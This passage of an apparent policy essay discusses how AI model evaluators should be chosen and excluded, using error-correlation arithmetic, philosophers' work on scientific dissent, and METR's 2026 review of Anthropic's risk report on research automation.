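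The claim that existing institutions can handle everyday harms is the weakest part of the defence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for its data and couldn't provide complete, credible figures on time. A law addressing an everyday harm doesn't guarantee a useful audit either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT says its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

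The size of the possible harm is a good reason for some evaluators to specialise in catastrophic risks, but it does little to justify a general licence that only those specialists can get.

### How much a sixth similar evaluator adds

The cost of uniformity is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose several evaluators estimate the share of dangerous tasks a model can complete. Assume that none of them is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many models, and that each evaluator's errors have the same variance, *σ*². If the errors of any two evaluators have correlation *r*, the average of *n* estimates has variance

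*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The *effective number* of evaluators is how many independent ones would give an equally accurate average:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five evaluators count as five if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. At *r* = 0.6, they count as 5 / 3.4, or 1.47. A sixth evaluator like them raises this only to 6 / 4, or 1.5, and adding more never raises it above 1 / 0.6, or 1.67.

An outsider's errors might be unrelated to the group's but typically twice as large, which gives them four times the variance. If readers weight the group's average and the outsider's estimate by their accuracy, the effective numbers of evaluators add up. The outsider counts as a quarter of an evaluator, so the total is 1.47 + 0.25, or 1.72. Adding this outsider therefore improves the result more than adding any number of insiders could.

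| Who contributes | Effective number | Standard error if each insider's is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar evaluators | 1.47 | 8.25 points |
| Six similar evaluators | 1.50 | 8.16 points |
| An unlimited number of similar evaluators | 1.67 | 7.75 points |
| Five similar evaluators and the outsider | 1.72 | 7.62 points |
| Five independent evaluators | 5.00 | 4.47 points |

Adding one outside critic to a uniform group still contributes little. Recruiting five evaluators with different training and data would help far more.

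The weight readers give the outsider also matters. The right weight here is about 15%. A newspaper that presented the group and the outsider as two equal sides would give the outsider 50%, and the standard error would rise to 10.8 points, which is higher than it would be without the outsider. This supports excluding the outsider only where readers can't or won't weigh sources sensibly.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that nobody is biased. If all five insiders underestimate models by 10 points because they use the same weak prompts, hiring more people like them won't remove the error. A biased outsider can also make the estimate worse, but at a weight of 15%, the outsider in the table would still improve accuracy on average unless its bias exceeded about 22 points.

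The correlation of 0.6 is invented, and the real one would be hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which is about AI models that give the same answers, found that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst makes different choices. Estimates for evaluators would have the same problem. Two evaluators who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 76%, a shared outlook could explain the difference, but so could variation in how hard the cases are. If half the cases are so easy that everybody gets them right, and each evaluator is right on 60% of the rest, two independent evaluators would also agree on 76% of cases.

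Dissenters would probably find the hard cases hard too, so admitting them reduces only the part of the correlation between evaluators' errors that comes from shared training, tools and beliefs.

### Philosophers on criticism and premature agreement

Philosophers of science have long asked when a community should trust its own agreement. Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), argued that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism. She set four conditions, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

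- Critics need recognised places to publish objections to evidence, methods and assumptions.
- The community must respond, so that its beliefs can change over time.
- Critics and defenders need some public standards that both can appeal to.
- Qualified people must have equal intellectual authority, which differences in knowledge can temper but political or economic power must not.

AI evaluation partly meets the first condition, since anyone can publish a blog post. It does worse on the second. For example, one person reported faults in SWE-bench Pro and got no reply. It is getting closer to meeting the third as governments and evaluators publish guides. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because when a developer grants one evaluator access, that evaluator gains much more authority than another who may be equally skilled.

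Kevin Zollman used mathematical models to show how a community can agree too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), each scientist repeatedly chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each uses whichever looks better, sees the results of some colleagues and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the new method is better but happens to give poor results at first, everyone who sees those results may abandon it, and nobody then collects the data needed to correct the mistake. Zollman found that scientists who saw fewer of each other's results took longer to agree but were more often right. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he found that stubbornness could also protect a community from this mistake, though communities did badly when scientists were stubborn and also saw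 few of each other's results.

His real-world example was stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. It took until the 1980s for others to show that bacteria often do.

A cruder calculation than Zollman's shows the trade-off. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time, and five teams each try a new method ten times. The teams keep the new method if it works in at least half of the trials they look at.

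| How the teams decide | All drop the new method although it works 60% of the time | At least one keeps it although it works only 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Together, on all 50 trials | 6% | 10% |
| Separately, each on its own ten | About 0.01% | 90% |

When the teams decide separately, they almost never lose a good method, but somebody usually goes on using a bad one.

Later work has narrowed Zollman's claim. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples and little difference between the methods. Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several of the model's simplifying assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the circumstances.

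AI evaluation resembles the hard cases, since it has a few dozen organisations and few AI models to learn from. But Zollman's simulations support letting dissenters continue their own experiments. A critic without access to an AI model can't run any, so excluding critics doesn't create the kind of diversity that helped in the simulations.

Dissent can also do harm. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some attacks on climate science slowed it down, because scientists had to spend time answering repeated objections and became afraid to state their findings plainly. They say dissent from a claim damages the search for knowledge when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it reduces risks to producers by increasing risks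 to the public, and these risks fall mainly on different people.

Suppose an evaluator hired by a developer relies on a badly run test to deny a claim that the developer's new model can help terrorists. This case meets all four of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. If the dissenter instead thinks the recognised evaluators have been too lenient, the third condition usually fails, because a false alarm mainly harms the developer. So even a strict reading of Biddle and Leuschner gives no reason to exclude most of the critics described here, who think evaluators are too close to the companies.

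Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. People disagree about which standards are right and how to weigh a producer's risks against the public's. Attempts to suppress bad dissent are therefore likely to suppress some good dissent too. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address what makes bad dissent persuasive, such as public distrust of scientists and the habit of treating disputes about values as disputes about facts.

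De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection is particularly strong for AI evaluation, where the standards are still unsettled. The argument over catastrophes and everyday harms is also largely about values, so removing one side from the list of approved evaluators wouldn't resolve it. But their objection leaves regulators with a practical problem, because somebody still has to decide who may handle an unreleased model.

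### A rule that ignores conclusions

One option is to exclude evaluators for misconduct or for failing a check of their work, but never for their conclusions. An auditor who invents readings, as many in Gujarat seem to have done, would lose the right to audit. So would an evaluator that leaked a developer's secrets, which Kalkar and colleagues also want regulators to punish. An evaluator that passed its checks and still called every recent model unsafe would not be excluded.

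The rule works well only if the checks have known answers, such as a skill planted in a model or a set of transcripts with agreed answers. If the check were agreement with the consensus, an evaluator like E in the earlier proficiency test could fail because it was better at drawing out a model's abilities. It would then be excluded for its conclusion, even though the stated reason was a failed check.

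An evaluator's conclusions could still prompt a check. One that says "unsafe" every time tells readers nothing, and a regulator would be right to test it with some harmless models. However, the regulator would have to check everyone else as often. Suppose a competent evaluator has a 5% chance of failing any one check through bad luck. If a regulator checks most evaluators once a year and a troublesome one ten times, the troublesome one has a 40% chance of failing at least once, even if it is competent. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing a mixture of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that attract credible complaints. Reviews prompted by complaints could easily fall on evaluators that companies dislike, so a regulator should exclude an evaluator only for a failure rate that random checks confirm.

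Misconduct is the easier charge to abuse. OpenAI's dismissals show what can go wrong, although they were employment decisions and this rule wouldn't have applied to them. If Korbak's account is accurate, he never received a specific accusation that he could answer. A fair version of the rule would require a written charge and a decision by someone other than the developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to settle disputes over access, and it could also decide misconduct charges.

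The rule conflicts with a suggestion by Kalkar and colleagues, who want to protect evaluations from ideological conflicts of interest as well as financial ones, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to measure the ideological ones. Balesni has said publicly that he thinks AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A regulator could treat that as a bias, or could equally disqualify someone for thinking the danger is nonsense. Kalkar and colleagues say that neutrality doesn't require having no views, only that the views don't decide the findings in advance. Under the rule tested here, the regulator would examine the work itself to see whether they had.

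Some dishonest evaluators would pass their checks and remain. The rule would also not help critics who were never invited, since it only limits the reasons for removing evaluators who have already been admitted. Those critics would need other measures, such as the grants for new entrants or the random assignment of evaluators described earlier.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic in May 2026

Recognised evaluators sometimes dissent. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found inadequate support for the section in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development.

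Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, so the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job alone. By August, when Anthropic published its next report, the size of that speed-up had become a central question.

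METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. But its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

METR kept its place after this criticism, but it accepted the company's conclusion, so its case is weak evidence about what happens to an evaluator that rejects such a conclusion.

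An unrecognised critic could have made some of the same points. Anyone reading the report closely could have noticed that it ignored partial automation. Opus 4.6 was on sale, so an outsider with enough money could also have tested its capabilities. But the miscounted answer would probably have been much harder to find without the non-public material that Anthropic gave METR.

The responses differed more. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, and wrote a second review to cover the changes. The individual who reported SWE-bench Pro's faulty tasks had public evidence and was broadly right, but the problem got wide attention only when OpenAI published its own audit about five months later.

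Bak-Coleman has had slightly more success. After he published his map of the AI Evaluator Forum's connections, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He read it and objected that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The Forum could fix these gaps without showing him any models. But if he suspected that one of its members had misread a developer's internal records, he would have no way to find out.
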